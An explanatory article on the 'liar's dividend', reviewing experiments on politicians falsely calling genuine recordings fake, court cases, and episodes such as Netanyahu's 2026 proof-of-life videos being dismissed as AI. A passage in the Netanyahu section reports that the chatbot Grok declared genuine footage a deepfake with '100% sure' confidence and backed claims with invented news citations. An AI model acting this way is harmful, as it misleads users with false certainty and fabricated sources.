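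Some denials may be true. People have disputed whether a video that allegedly exposed the Brazilian governor João Doria in a sex scandal was genuine, and until that is settled, the case is not evidence for or against the liar's dividend.

Schiff and colleagues distinguish two ways of calling true information fake, neither of which requires a deepfake to exist. Informational uncertainty means saying that nobody can know what is real any more. Asked in 2017 about pictures of police violence in Catalonia, the Spanish foreign minister Alfonso Dastis said he had seen fake photos dating back to 2012 and advised patience. Oppositional rallying means blaming opponents or the media for the supposed fake and urging supporters to unite. When tapes emerged on which the American mayor Jim Fouts insulted women and Black people, he called them "phony, engineered tapes" and accused his opponents of trying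 to hijack a Martin Luther King Day ceremony, although experts had confirmed the tapes were genuine.

The two strategies should work on different people. Someone who wants to know the truth may become less sure after hearing that fakes are everywhere, while a loyal supporter mainly needs a reason to stay loyal.

### Five experiments on false denials

Schiff and colleagues ran their five experiments, on 15,287 American adults, between February 2021 and November 2022. Each scandal was a remark by a real politician that many people would find insensitive or embarrassing, usually about race, ethnicity or gender. *Supporting Material for “The Liar’s Dividend”* names the four politicians as the Democrats Jesse Jackson and John Murtha and the Republicans Tim James and Todd Akin. None held or was seeking office, so the experiments could not affect a real election.

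Some participants watched a clip of about ten seconds, and others read a report based on its transcript. Most then read a reply that the researchers had invented for the politician. In one version he said that it is hard to know what is true these days, and in another he blamed his opponents. The comparison group usually saw no reply, as if the politician were waiting for the scandal to pass. Participants then said whether they would support the politician, defend him against critics, vote for him and donate to him. The researchers combined these answers into one measure of support.

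Both types of denial worked against written reports. Across the four experiments that compared denials with silence, informational uncertainty raised support for the politician by 0.17 standard deviations and oppositional rallying raised it by 0.21. In the first experiment, 44 percent of those who saw no reply said they would not support the politician, compared with 32 to 34 percent of those who read a denial.

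Oppositional rallying raised support by 0.17 SD among people from the other party and 0.28 SD among people from the politician's own party. Schiff and colleagues had expected opponents to resist, or even to punish the politician for claiming fakery. But the individual answers show that few opponents were won over. The following figures come from the text part of the fourth experiment, which had the most attentive participants.

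| "I would support the politician" | No reply | Informational uncertainty | Oppositional rallying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own party: agree or strongly agree | 23% | 40% | 36% |
| Independents: agree or strongly agree | 11% | 13% | 14% |
| Other party: agree or strongly agree | 3% | 6% | 4% |
| Other party: strongly disagree | 72% | 55% | 59% |

The denials won back some of the politician's own supporters and made opponents less hostile. Independents mostly moved from disagreement to a neutral answer. In an election, the politician would therefore benefit mostly from supporters, along with any opponents no longer angry enough to vote.

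### Why video was harder to deny

In two experiments, Schiff and colleagues tested both denials on participants who had watched video of the politician making the remark. The only clear gain among the four results came in November 2022, when oppositional rallying raised support by 0.14 standard deviations. Neither denial helped the politician in February 2021.

The other results do not prove that denying a video is useless. On a version of the 2022 measure that left out donations, the informational uncertainty denial produced a gain of 0.06 SD, with a margin of error of about 0.10 SD either way, so a gain of 0.15 SD would also fit the data. With the two denials combined, the gain against video was 0.11 SD, distinguishable from zero. The safest reading is that video weakened the denial but did not always eliminate its effect.

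The gap between text and video may exist because people trust what they see, but some of it may also come from the wording of the denials. After a written report, the politician said that the story was false and misleading, which could mean that reporters had left out the context. After a video, he had to say that someone had manufactured it, which is a bolder and more specific claim.

The 2022 result has several possible explanations. The share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22 percent in the first experiment to 8 percent in the fourth. The fourth also took place just after the midterm elections, when partisan feeling was probably stronger, and recruited people from a different survey panel. Brookings' *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes and actual deepfakes* favours the first explanation, that false claims may become more effective as awareness grows, but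 one success in four tests cannot confirm this.

Party loyalty could help such a denial succeed even when the evidence is on video. Barari and colleagues found that people are quick to doubt scandals in their own party without hearing a denial, so a politician who calls a genuine video fake is telling some supporters what they already suspect.

### Does the denial change what people believe?

The evidence is mixed on whether the gain comes from people no longer believing the scandal. In three of the four experiments that compared denials with silence, the researchers found no clear change in belief. They suspected their question was ambiguous, because someone asked whether "the story" is true might be thinking of the scandal or of the politician's account of it. In the last experiment, they quoted the words and asked whether the politician "really said" them. Without a reply, 44 percent believed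 he had, compared with 35 or 36 percent after a denial.

That is a fall of about 0.15 SD, slightly smaller than the typical gain in support. People who believed the denial also supported the politician more, but that could be because people who already like a politician are more likely to believe him.

Support can also rise without any change in belief. A denial may make a politician look like a fighter, or signal that he shares a voter's dislike of the press. In the second experiment, participants who believed the denial were no less likely to believe the scandal. This makes little sense if everyone was reasoning carefully about the facts, so some may have been expressing sympathy for the politician rather than judging the evidence.

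Trust in the media did not fall in any of the comparisons with silence. The researchers had predicted a drop, but only 23 to 33 percent of the comparison groups trusted the media, which left limited room for one. A single denial is also a weak test of what years of such denials might do.

### Apology and plain denial

Comparing a denial with silence can overstate how well the denial works, because any reply might be better than none. The third experiment, with 2,996 participants, therefore compared three replies to the written scandals: an apology, a plain denial and a claim of misinformation based on informational uncertainty.

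The claim of misinformation raised support by 0.10 standard deviations (SD) more than the apology did, while the plain denial did not clearly raise support more than the apology. The claim of misinformation also did not clearly raise support more than the plain denial. The difference was 0.06 SD, with a margin of error from a slight loss to a gain of about 0.15 SD.

This comparison matters most for the argument about deepfakes. If a politician can do almost as well by saying "I never said that" as by calling a recording fake, most of the benefit was available to liars before deepfakes, and the fear of fakes adds little. Schiff and colleagues suggest that widespread distrust may now make plain denials more effective too. Their experiment cannot test this, because no comparable experiment was done before people worried about fake news.

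Participants who read the claim of misinformation believed the scandal 0.33 SD less than those who read the apology, and trusted the media 0.12 SD less. The plain denial had similar effects. Denials did not lower media trust compared with silence, so the apology probably raised it by confirming that the reporters were right.

### Can a fact-check remove the gain?

*Cry “Fake News” and Gain Support* (de Kleer, 2024), a short journal summary of the research, reports that fact-checking can eliminate the gains from the liar's dividend. The paper it summarizes does say this, but the evidence is thinner than the summary suggests.

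The test was part of the second experiment, with 2,518 participants, and used only written scandals and the informational uncertainty denial. After the denial, some participants read a statement from a supposedly non-partisan fact-checking organisation saying it had found evidence that the politician did make the comments. According to the *Supporting Material*, the denial alone raised support by 0.077 SD compared with silence, less than half the average across the experiments and not quite distinguishable from zero. With the fact-check added, support was 0.012 SD lower than with silence.

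The fact-check therefore removed a gain that may not have existed in that sample. If the groups were equal in size, the drop of about 0.09 SD is borderline statistically significant. The result is encouraging, but nobody tested a fact-check against oppositional rallying, which gives supporters a reason to distrust the fact-checker as well. Outside the experiment, the politician could also respond to the fact-check. Participants showed little interest in more checking, and fewer than 2 percent clicked on the links offered at the end about spotting fake news and deepfakes.

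The figure of −0.012 SD also means that participants who learned the politician had lied about the scandal supported him about as much as participants who had heard no reply at all. If that holds more widely, a false denial could help a politician and would do him little harm if exposed.

### A much larger effect in Germany

Grohmann, Halle and Appel, in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, doubted that video was as safe from denial as the American results suggested. About half of the American clips were somewhat familiar to participants, which may have made them more believable. In early 2024 the researchers therefore showed German participants genuine footage of two American state politicians few Germans would know: Dade Phelan, Republican speaker of the Texas House of Representatives, and Robin Comey, a Democratic legislator in Connecticut.

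Both slurred their speech and paused often. Participants had to imagine finding the clip on social media with an allegation that the politician had been drunk. Half then read a statement that used the informational uncertainty strategy by calling the video a deepfake, and the other half read an apology.

Calling the recording a deepfake led to much higher ratings of leadership ability than apologizing did. On a seven-point scale, Phelan scored 4.39 after the deepfake claim and 2.97 after the apology, and Comey scored 4.07 and 3.01. The average difference was 1.22 points, or about one standard deviation, which is ten times the advantage of denial over apology that Schiff and colleagues found for written scandals.

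The deepfake claim also made participants doubt the genuine footage more. They rated the videos from 1 (not manipulated) to 7 (manipulated), with 4 meaning undecided. Phelan's clip scored 5.21 after the deepfake claim and 4.09 after the apology, and Comey's scored 4.12 and 3.32. Viewers were undecided about Phelan's clip even after he had apparently apologised for it. In the researchers' statistical model, doubt about the video accounted for only 0.20 of the 1.22-point advantage.

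### Why the comparison with an apology matters

The apology itself probably did harm. The clips showed slurred speech but no drinking, so illness, exhaustion or medication could also have explained them. An apology confirmed the allegation, and being drunk at work bears directly on whether someone can lead. The difference between the two groups therefore combines any gain from the denial with the harm done by the apology, and the experiment cannot separate them. Grohmann and colleagues suggest adding a group that sees no response.

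One of the American experiments also used an apology as the comparison, so this choice alone can't explain why the German effect was ten times as large. The effects probably differed because the apologies gave participants different information. Participants in the American experiment had already read the offensive remark, so the apology told them little new and may have earned some credit for honesty. In the German experiment, the apology supplied proof that participants had lacked.

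The small German sample does not explain the gap. Only 182 people remained after the researchers removed careless answers, but the margin of error around the 1.22-point effect runs from about 0.9 to 1.6, so chance could not have made a tiny effect look this large. The sample does make the result harder to apply elsewhere. Students made up 62.6 percent of participants, the average age was about 30, and none of them could have voted for either politician or had any loyalty to their parties. People easily change their opinions of politicians they don't know, as they did in the experiments with invented politicians.

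The later date may have mattered too. By 2024 deepfakes were better and more people knew about them, which would make a denial more plausible. But the German and American experiments also differed in country, type of scandal, familiarity of the clips and the reply used for comparison, so no one can tell how much each difference contributed. Repeating the American video experiment now, with silence, a plain denial and an apology as comparisons, would show whether the later date mattered.

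| Reply | Evidence | Compared with | Advantage of claiming a fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informational uncertainty | Text, 2021–2022 | Silence | 0.17 SD |
| Oppositional rallying | Text, 2021–2022 | Silence | 0.21 SD |
| Informational uncertainty | Video, 2021 and 2022 | Silence | Not distinguishable from zero |
| Oppositional rallying | Video, 2021 | Silence | Not distinguishable from zero |
| Oppositional rallying | Video, 2022 | Silence | 0.14 SD |
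| Informational uncertainty | Text, 2021 | Plain denial | 0.06 SD, not distinguishable from zero |
| Informational uncertainty | Text, 2021 | Apology | 0.10 SD |
| Informational uncertainty (Grohmann and colleagues) | Video, 2024 | Apology | About 1 SD, on leadership ability |

### A denial that almost nobody believed

Outside experiments, researchers can seldom tell how a politician would have fared without denying a recording, but they can see how people responded to the denial. Mohamed (2025), in *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, examined a case from the war in Sudan. In the summer of 2023 someone leaked a recording in which the Sudanese politician Mubarak Ardol and two others made controversial comments about the 2018 revolution and leading political figures. On 16 July Ardol published a "joint public statement" on X with one of the others, Nour Al-Daem Taha, saying the recording was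 made with AI, but investigators found it was authentic.

The statement combined both strategies. Ardol argued that samples of the men's voices were publicly available and that software could now imitate anyone, even the dead. He also blamed their political rivals for the supposed forgery.

Mohamed classified 105 of the most-liked replies to the post. The writers rejected Ardol's claim in 91.4 percent of them, accepted it in 1.9 percent (two comments), and were uncertain in 2.9 percent.

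About a third of the reasons Mohamed identified in the comments were that AI could not have made such a recording. Commenters mentioned inside jokes, local slang and voices talking over each other, and one pointed to a navigation device audible in the background. Others said that Ardol should stand by his words, or that they had long known his character. A few mocked him as too unimportant to fake.

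The sample is limited because people who reply to a politician on X are not typical of the public, and choosing the most-liked replies favours what the crowd already thinks. Hostility may have mattered as much as good judgement. When Mohamed classified replies to a post containing a deepfake of Sudan's army chief, Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, 82.1 percent were also distrustful. Most of the reasons concerned the person who posted it or the politics of the claim, and only about a tenth concerned AI.

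The case still shows that a denial can fail completely in a country at war, with weak media and many rumours. It may be a poor guide to future cases, however, because voice cloning has improved greatly since 2023 and "AI cannot do this yet" is now a much weaker argument.

### Other leaders who blamed AI

In April 2023, two audio clips circulated in which Palanivel Thiaga Rajan, then finance minister of the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, seemed to accuse members of his own party of corruption. He called the clips machine-made fabrications. Independent experts who later examined them for the news site Rest of World judged the second authentic but could not reach a firm verdict on the first. By then he had lost the finance ministry and moved to a less powerful post. It is unknown whether his denial spared him a worse outcome.

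Mbofana (2026) writes in *Has AI now created a world of fake or unreliable evidence?* that when recordings of prominent people leak in Zimbabwe, those implicated almost always blame AI and voice cloning. His article is an opinion column that names no particular case, so it is better evidence that such denials are common than that they work. Some of the recordings could also be fake.

A recent French example is harder to classify. On 21 October 2026, four days after riots in France, President Emmanuel Macron accused foreign politicians of spreading AI-generated images of events that never happened. *Macron's AI-fake claims and the crisis of video evidence* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that he did not say which images he meant or how anyone had established that they were fake. Fabricated pictures of the riots did circulate, including one of a demonstrator dressed as the Pink Panther, but so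 did genuine footage of violence and looting.

Macron may therefore have been right, and nothing shows that he called a genuine recording fake. But fact-checkers cannot refute an unspecific accusation, and listeners may apply it to any clip they dislike. The newsletter Popular AI proposes that officials who call footage fake should name the clip, describe a check that others can repeat, and correct themselves if they are wrong. This would make false denials much easier to identify.

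### Denials in court

A politician can call a recording fake and change the subject. In court, someone has to decide whether the recording is genuine, and the opposing party can call experts, produce the original file and question witnesses under oath.

One of the best-known American attempts came in the case of Guy Reffitt, whom prosecutors accused of bringing a handgun to the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021. His lawyer argued that evidence against him might be AI-generated, according to the entry *Liar's dividend* on Kris Yotam's wiki. The jury convicted Reffitt in March 2022. In 2023 Tesla's lawyers made a similar argument in a lawsuit over a fatal crash, refusing to confirm recorded statements by Elon Musk about the company's driver-assistance system on the grounds that famous people are frequent targets of deepfakes. The judge found this troubling and tentatively ordered Musk to answer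 questions about the statements under oath. The argument thus risked leaving Musk worse off, since lying under oath is a crime.

Two failures don't prove that the tactic never works in court. A criminal defendant has one advantage over a politician, because the prosecution must prove its case beyond reasonable doubt. Dashti adds that a claim of fakery can be useful even if it never convinces the judges. Suggesting that a video may be a deepfake costs almost nothing, while answering the suggestion can require the original device, platform records and forensic experts. This can delay a trial and exhaust an opponent with less money.

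The same imbalance can hurt defendants, who may be unable to afford an expert when the recording against them really is fake. Dashti's proposal for the International Criminal Court is meant to limit both problems. The party presenting a recording first gives basic evidence of its origin. An objector must then name a specific reason for doubt, and the judges order only as much checking as that reason justifies.

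Judges can also compare a video with satellite images, weather records and testimony. This helps because some technical checks prove less than they seem to. For example, a digital fingerprint taken when investigators collect a file can show that nobody has changed it since, but not that it was genuine when they collected it. The International Criminal Court has not yet ruled on a deepfake objection, so Dashti's proposal remains untested there.

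### When the denial pays

A false denial is most likely to work when the audience has only a description of the evidence. Written reports of the American scandals were easier for a politician to dismiss as mistaken than video was. A recording is also easier to deny when a newspaper prints only quotations from it than when it publishes the recording too. Audio falls somewhere between text and video. Ardol's critics found plenty to check in his recording, but no experiment has measured how well a denial works against sound alone. Audio is also what leaks most often, and software can copy a voice from a few seconds of speech.

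Denial also helps a politician more when the recording suggests an offence without proving it, as slurred speech did in the German experiment, because an honest answer would supply the missing evidence. When the recording already proves the offence, admitting it does less harm. Supporters then have little to reinterpret, and a politician with a bad reputation, like Ardol, may find that nobody believes his denial over the recording.

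Timing probably matters as well. In the experiments, participants read the denial straight after the scandal and answered the questions minutes later. A politician who needs doubt to last only until polling day can ignore experts who confirm the recording a month afterwards, and the American fact-check suggests that voters may not punish the lie when they find out. A defendant has to worry about the experts because they give their findings before the verdict. A quick, convincing check therefore removes much of the incentive to lie, and a digital signature could remove more, since nobody can plausibly deny a signed recording in the model by Darapaneni and colleagues.

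We don't know how often a politician can use the excuse, because every participant in these experiments saw it only once or twice. Repetition might teach people to doubt either every recording or the politician. Voters who have learned to ignore false claims of fakery may also ignore true ones. If viewers trust a video over the politician who disowns it, an official targeted by a real deepfake will struggle to be believed too. Schiff and colleagues warn that officials who truthfully call a video fake may get no "truth-teller's dividend" either.

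## Genuine statements that the public refuses to believe

Viewers may also reject a genuine recording of an official even when the official vouches for it, as in the cases below. The best documented case is that of Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, who spent several days in March 2026 trying to prove that he was alive.

### From six fingers to a missing ring

The rumour of Netanyahu's death began without a suspicious video. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, and by 3 March people were claiming that a drone had killed him, according to *Has Israel's Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu Been Killed in a Drone Airstrike?* (Ahmad, 2026). *A narrative that Netanyahu died spread widely on social media* (Tuquero, 2026), published by the fact-checking site PolitiFact, traces the rumour from 9 March, when people claimed that Iranian missiles had killed Netanyahu's brother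 and others found it suspicious that two American envoys had cancelled a trip to Israel. On 11 March Netanyahu missed a military cabinet meeting, and a video with signs of AI generation showed a man resembling him lying on rubble.

On 12 March Netanyahu gave his first press conference of the war, taking reporters' questions by video link. Users of X then shared a blurry still in which his right hand seemed to have six fingers. Because deformed hands were a well-known flaw of early AI images, these users concluded that the footage was AI-generated and that he must be dead. Even if the footage had been AI-generated, that would not have proved his death, because living politicians publish AI videos too. Netanyahu posted one about the politician Gadi Eisenkot in July, according to *Netanyahu AI video sparks outrage over figure resembling Eisenkot’s fallen son* (Fox, 2026).

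Fact-checkers responded within a day. In *No, Netanyahu didn't have six fingers during his press conference*, Tuquero (2026) compared the still with the full recording and found five fingers on each hand. A trick of the light had probably made part of his palm look like another finger. But on 13 March Grok, the chatbot built into X, told users that the hand clearly had six fingers and that it could find no matching original from major news outlets, although the Israeli government had published the whole briefing on YouTube and Reuters and Bloomberg had reported on it.

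On 15 March Netanyahu posted a video from a café near Jerusalem. He joked that he was "dying for coffee" and held up both hands so viewers could count his fingers. Users then objected that the coffee in his cup never moved, that his jacket pocket jumped, and that coffee stains disappeared. Some said the café's till showed a date in 2024, but Scroll.in reports that it showed 15 March 2026. Grok called the video a deepfake, and NDTV quotes one reply in which it was "100% sure". Grok later partly reversed its assessment, according to The Online Citizen's *Netizens cry deepfake as Netanyahu posts videos* (2026).

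The next day Netanyahu posted a video of himself greeting people outdoors. This time viewers noticed a ring visible on his finger in some frames and missing in others. X attached a Community Note, a correction written by users, who cited the ring and called the footage fake. On 17 March he appeared with the American ambassador, Mike Huckabee, and again mentioned his five fingers.

*Is The Israeli PM Alive?* (Chowdhury, 2026) describes how the Indian fact-checking site BOOM sent the café video to WITNESS, a human rights group that specialises in video. WITNESS runs a Deepfakes Rapid Response Force that connects journalists with forensic specialists, and it passed the video to three independent teams. The teams checked the lip movements, face, motion and pixels, and all three found no significant evidence of AI manipulation. One tool had flagged pixels around the cup, which the experts attributed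 to the strong contrast between the cup and the prime minister's jacket. They thought the blurred background and smooth skin came from a phone's portrait mode, and they judged the video very likely authentic. They did not examine the press conference or the outdoor video.

### How ordinary compression comes to look like AI

To keep video files small, compression software stores a complete picture only occasionally. For the frames in between, it mostly stores instructions for moving or slightly changing blocks of an earlier picture, and it discards fine detail that viewers seldom miss. Platforms usually compress a video again when someone uploads it, so re-uploaded copies lose more detail.

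This can produce every oddity that looked suspicious in the Netanyahu videos. If the surface of the coffee barely changes, the software may copy the same block from frame to frame, so the coffee looks frozen. If the software moves a block by slightly the wrong distance, a pocket seems to jump. A ring is small and shiny and sits on a moving hand, so it can vanish into the blur and return with the next complete picture. IBTimes UK's *'Proof-Of-Life' Or Deepfake?* gives a similar explanation of the ring and adds that lighting can have the same effect. The stains probably disappeared because of a cut between two shots.

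AI video generators make mistakes that look much like compression errors, such as losing track of a small object. If rings also often vanish in heavily compressed genuine videos, a vanishing ring barely changes the odds that a video is fake.

In *Reality Perception Gap*, Liu, Luan and colleagues (2026) tested whether people could tell AI-made videos from genuine footage. Some of the genuine footage had camera faults such as hunting autofocus and grainy low light, and the researchers simulated repeated uploads of the clips to social media. The 212 students and 13 AI specialists who judged 22 of the clips caught 44.5 percent of the fakes and wrongly called 33.1 percent of the genuine clips AI-generated. Their discernment score (d′) was about 0.3, which is close to no ability to tell the two apart. The specialists did no better than the students.

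Compression also weakens the software that people might use to check whether a video is genuine. Liu and colleagues tested 18 detectors, and none caught more than 15 percent of the fakes when set to flag only 1 percent of genuine videos. One of the best at first ranked a fake as more suspicious than a genuine clip 93 percent of the time, but after five rounds of compression it did little better than chance. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* found that simulated social media sharing reduced the proportion of fakes caught by one group of AI models from 46 percent to 1.4 percent.

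A detector's failure to find traces of AI in a compressed copy is therefore weak evidence that the video is genuine. The evidence for the café video is stronger because some of the teams' methods examined movement and gaze, which depend less on fine detail. The café also published its own photographs of the visit, and the beams and shelves in Netanyahu's video matched footage of the interior from September 2025. The detection company GetReal Security found no sign of AI in the café video, but two Northwestern University researchers who analysed the videos got mixed results. People determined to doubt the videos could cite whichever tool had flagged them.

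### Why more proof did not help

Each new video gave doubters more to examine. One minute of video at 30 frames a second contains 1,800 frames. If only one frame in a thousand looked odd, and the odd frames fell at random, that minute would have about an 84 percent chance of containing at least one. Figures from Liu and colleagues suggest a similar effect across several clips. A viewer with a 33 percent chance of mistaking any one genuine clip for a fake would have a 70 percent chance of doing so at least once in three clips.

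Doubters also treated one strange frame as proof of a fake but gave no weight to thousands of normal frames. Tal Hagin, an analyst of wartime disinformation, told Chowdhury that when people learned they were wrong about the fingers, they went on to the next supposed clue without reconsidering the rest. Netanyahu counted his fingers for the camera, but this did not show that he was real, because current AI generators can draw five fingers. It also invited viewers to look for something else.

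Netanyahu's videos all came from the same source, so anyone who suspected his office of faking the press conference had the same reason to suspect the café video. The suspicion had some basis. A few months earlier, researchers at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab had found that an Israeli-backed campaign used AI-generated videos to encourage Iranians to overthrow their government. Citizen Lab's *Netanyahu Posts ‘Proof of Life’ Video* (2026) reports that the lab's researcher Alberto Fittarelli thought the prime minister's difficulty being believed showed that the risk "cuts both ways".

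### Chatbots and crowds as judges

Many people asked Grok because a machine seemed neutral. But Grok is a general chatbot that writes its answers from the question, the picture and whatever its search finds. It is not a forensic tool with a known error rate, and "100% sure" was not a measured level of confidence.

Grok's answer about the café video relied little on the picture. Its reasons were that a prime minister would not discuss secret operations in a public café, that nobody had reported the event, and that the original post had described the clip as unreleased AI technology. A lack of news reports is weak evidence against a video posted the same day, and the post's label was the claim Grok was supposed to check. Users then quoted Grok's answer as independent confirmation, which Chowdhury describes as a feedback loop.

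During the same war, reporters found that Grok also made the opposite mistake, calling some AI-generated footage genuine. Sam Gregory, the director of WITNESS, told Chowdhury that Grok had also backed false claims about real footage from Iran with invented citations to the New York Times and Al Jazeera. Because Grok errs in both directions, making it readier to accept footage as genuine would not solve the problem.

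Community Notes failed for a different reason. X publishes a note when contributors who have often disagreed in the past rate it as helpful. This makes it harder for one political side to impose its view, but people on both sides may share the same wrong idea about compression. Indicator, which examined notes on misleading footage of the Iran war, concluded that crowdsourced notes still need professional fact-checking. The complaint about the ring was new on 16 March, so contributors had little professional fact-checking to draw on.

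Reliable verification was slow. Chowdhury published the three teams' verdict on 20 March, five days after the café video appeared. Human rights groups now have WITNESS's experts check genuine footage of conflicts before anyone disputes it. This takes time and money, and Fittarelli points out that not everyone can afford to verify everything.

### Gabon, Washington and Sudan

In October 2018 President Ali Bongo of Gabon suffered a stroke in Saudi Arabia. His government at first said he had severe fatigue, and he stayed abroad for months. In a New Year video address released by the government, he slurred some words and seemed unable to move his right arm. Political opponents suggested that the video was a deepfake. On 7 January 2019 soldiers seized the state radio station and tried to take power, but loyal forces defeated them within hours.

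The common claim that a suspected deepfake set off Gabon's 2019 coup attempt goes further than the evidence. The soldiers' leader said President Ali Bongo's New Year's address had strengthened doubts about his ability to govern, which a genuine video of a sick man can also do. Later forensic examinations found no sign of manipulation, and Bongo's stroke explains his odd appearance.

On 7 January 2021, the day after his supporters broke into the US Capitol, Donald Trump posted a video acknowledging that a new administration would take office on 20 January. Some of his supporters called it a deepfake. These supporters still trusted him. He had told them for two months that he had won the election, and rejecting the video let them go on believing him.

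Soon after war broke out in Sudan in April 2023, supporters of the army claimed that Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, known as Hemedti, who leads the opposing Rapid Support Forces, was dead and that his recordings were made with AI. His long absence from public view lent support to the claim, and Sudan's ambassador to Libya said on television that he had died, according to Geeska. Independent analysis found with high confidence that the recordings were authentic, as African Arguments' *The Deepfake is a powerful weapon in the war in Sudan* reports. One well-known pro-army commentator still claimed to have analysed Hemedti's voice and movements and found either an AI-generated robot or a double who had had plastic surgery. Sudan Tribune's *Disinformation and deepfakes emerge as silent killers in Sudan’s digital war* (2026) describes the story as a deliberate, months-long attempt to unsettle his forces'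 supporters.

| Speaker | Absent or distrusted? | Why some people hoped it was fake | What seemed wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netanyahu, 2026 | Few wartime appearances; widely distrusted abroad | Hostility to him and to the war | Hand, coffee, ring |
| Bongo, 2018–2019 | Abroad for months; government had concealed his illness | Opponents wanted him replaced | Speech and stiff arm |
| Trump, 2021 | Neither, among those who doubted | Supporters wanted him to stay in office | Mainly the message itself |
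| Hemedti, from 2023 | Long absence; the enemy in a war | Hope of punishment or peace | Voice and movement |

Only the motive is present in all four cases. An official's absence makes a death or an illness plausible before any video appears, and poor copies give people details to argue about, but Trump's supporters needed neither. None of the cases had a judge whom both sides accepted. Forensic experts cleared Bongo's video only after the coup attempt, and Mohamed says many people in Sudan accuse fact-checkers of bias. Motive can also make people accept a recording, as may have happened with the hostile commenters who rejected Mubarak Ardol's denial.

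### Ordinary rumours in new words?

Claims that a leader's genuine statement is a deepfake may be ordinary rumours of the kind that surround absent leaders, now described in terms of AI. Such rumours can spread without deepfakes. When Nigeria's president Muhammadu Buhari spent months of 2017 in London for medical treatment, a rumour spread that he had died and that a Sudanese double had replaced him. In December 2018 he had to tell an audience in Poland that he was the real Buhari.

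Much of the evidence from the Netanyahu case fits this explanation. The rumour of his death was at least nine days old by the time of the press conference and had begun on Iranian state media, according to The Forward. The most widely viewed post that Tuquero mentions, with 8.3 million views, had nothing to do with AI. It showed the US treasury secretary leaving a television interview because the president wanted to see him, with the caption "Netanyahu is dead". In Sudan, people variously explained away Hemedti's appearances as a twin, a double, a robot or AI. Some of Trump's supporters likewise accepted his video as real but looked for a coded message in it.

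Someone who claims that a double is standing in for an official has to explain where the double came from and why family and colleagues keep quiet, but anyone can call a video AI-generated without naming a culprit. Doubters can also treat every blurred frame as evidence of AI, so each genuine appearance can revive the rumour it was meant to end. In 2026 they could also ask a chatbot, which agreed with them within seconds.

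AI therefore probably did not start the rumours about Netanyahu or Hemedti, but it may well have helped them persist despite genuine videos. The available data are too limited to show whether it did. The monitoring tool Rolli IQ counted the phrase "Netanyahu is dead" 218,580 times on six platforms between 9 and 17 March, but a single total does not show whether the rumour grew faster after people noticed the supposed sixth finger. Daily counts that separated posts about AI from the rest would be a better test.

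### How many people believed it

The count of 218,580 does not measure belief either, because it includes people who repeated the phrase to mock or correct it, and one person may have posted it many times. Even posts that look sincere can be ambiguous. The influencer Guy Christensen wrote that Netanyahu's death was "too good to be true" and added "One can only hope", which expresses a wish at least as clearly as a belief.

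Press coverage often went beyond this evidence. The headline of All Israel News' *The AI wars* says that millions continued to believe Netanyahu was dead, but social media reach cannot establish that. Chowdhury writes that the internet had already made up its mind about the café video. That may be true of the people who posted about it, but they are a small and unusual part of the video's audience.

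Opinion polls show how many people distrusted Netanyahu, but people can distrust him without doubting that he is alive. Pew Research Center's *Americans’ views of Israel, Netanyahu have turned more negative* found in late March that 59 percent of Americans had no confidence in him to do the right thing in world affairs, while 27 percent did. The Yeshiva World's *Poll* reported that 51 percent of Israelis surveyed in February disbelieved his account of the decisions that preceded the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023.

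The nearest thing to a measure of belief comes from Sudan. Mohamed reports a survey by the fact-checking organisation Beam Reports about the rumour of Hemedti's death. Of 378 people who had later seen a video of him, 52.6 percent believed it was real, and 47.4 percent distrusted it or were unsure. These figures suggest that disbelief in a genuine recording can spread well beyond a few vocal accounts. They do not show how many people thought the video was fake, because the 47.4 percent includes people who were unsure. They also do not show how many thought Hemedti was dead, since a person could believe that he was alive and that his side had still faked the video.

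## Effects on trust in the news media and in government

People who distrust a leader may refuse to believe genuine recordings of him, as happened with Netanyahu and Hemedti. The fifth claim in the argument is about the reverse effect, that deepfakes and the doubt they cast on recordings lower trust in the press and in government. Trust in both has fallen to a very low level in the United States, but there is little evidence that deepfakes caused any of the decline.

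Deepfakes could reduce trust in the news media and government directly, if people believe a fake that discredits the government, or indirectly, if people stop believing recordings and then stop trusting the institutions that rely on them. AlgoSoc's opinion essay *Not Just Fake News* (2026) argues that the loss of trust in information generally is the greater danger. The best experiment on trust in government tested only the direct effect.

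### A bridge collapse that never happened

*False failures, real distrust* (Ahmed, Masood and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 303 Americans and 310 Singaporeans, recruited from an online panel in June 2023 with quotas for age and gender. Some participants saw an AI-generated picture of a collapsed bridge, captioned as a social media post. The bridge was in Detroit for the Americans and in the west of Singapore for the Singaporeans. The comparison groups saw nothing. Everyone then rated the statement "I do not trust the government to do the right thing" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

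Distrust among Americans averaged 3.48 after seeing the picture and 3.19 without seeing it, a difference of 0.24 standard deviations. This difference was barely statistically significant, and could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to nearly half a standard deviation. In Singapore there was no real difference, with averages of 2.46 after seeing the picture and 2.51 without seeing it.

The Singaporean result is also imprecise and is consistent with a true effect of almost 0.2 SD. The difference between the two countries' results is small enough to be due to chance, so the experiment does not establish that Singaporeans are more resistant.

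Ahmed and colleagues suggest that Singaporeans trust their government more, rarely see infrastructure fail and know their small country well enough to recognise a false collapse. But the researchers did not ask participants whether they believed the picture. If most Singaporeans recognised it as fake, the result is weak evidence of how a convincing fake would affect their trust.

The researchers also tested whether people who reason more carefully were less affected, but scores on a short reasoning test made no difference. Education did seem to matter in the United States. In their model, the picture raised distrust by about 0.6 points among people one standard deviation below the average level of education, and by almost nothing among people one standard deviation above it. This result was borderline statistically significant, and the researchers looked for it after the reasoning test showed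 no effect, so it needs to be repeated.

The picture showed an event but no official, so it could not make anyone doubt what officials say. The experiment also cannot show that AI mattered, because the comparison group saw nothing. A genuine photograph of a collapsed bridge or a false written report might have raised distrust just as much.

### When the fake shows an official

Experiments that show people a fake official and then measure trust in government are hard to find. *Deepfakes and the Erosion of U.S. Democracy* (Ringdahl, 2025), an undergraduate thesis, comes close, with an experiment in which 104 people saw real or AI-manipulated media. Those who saw deepfakes trusted public figures and US government institutions slightly less, especially if they found the fake realistic. With about 50 people in each group, chance could move the difference by almost 0.4 standard deviations in either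 direction, so the slight drop is very weak evidence that deepfakes reduce trust.

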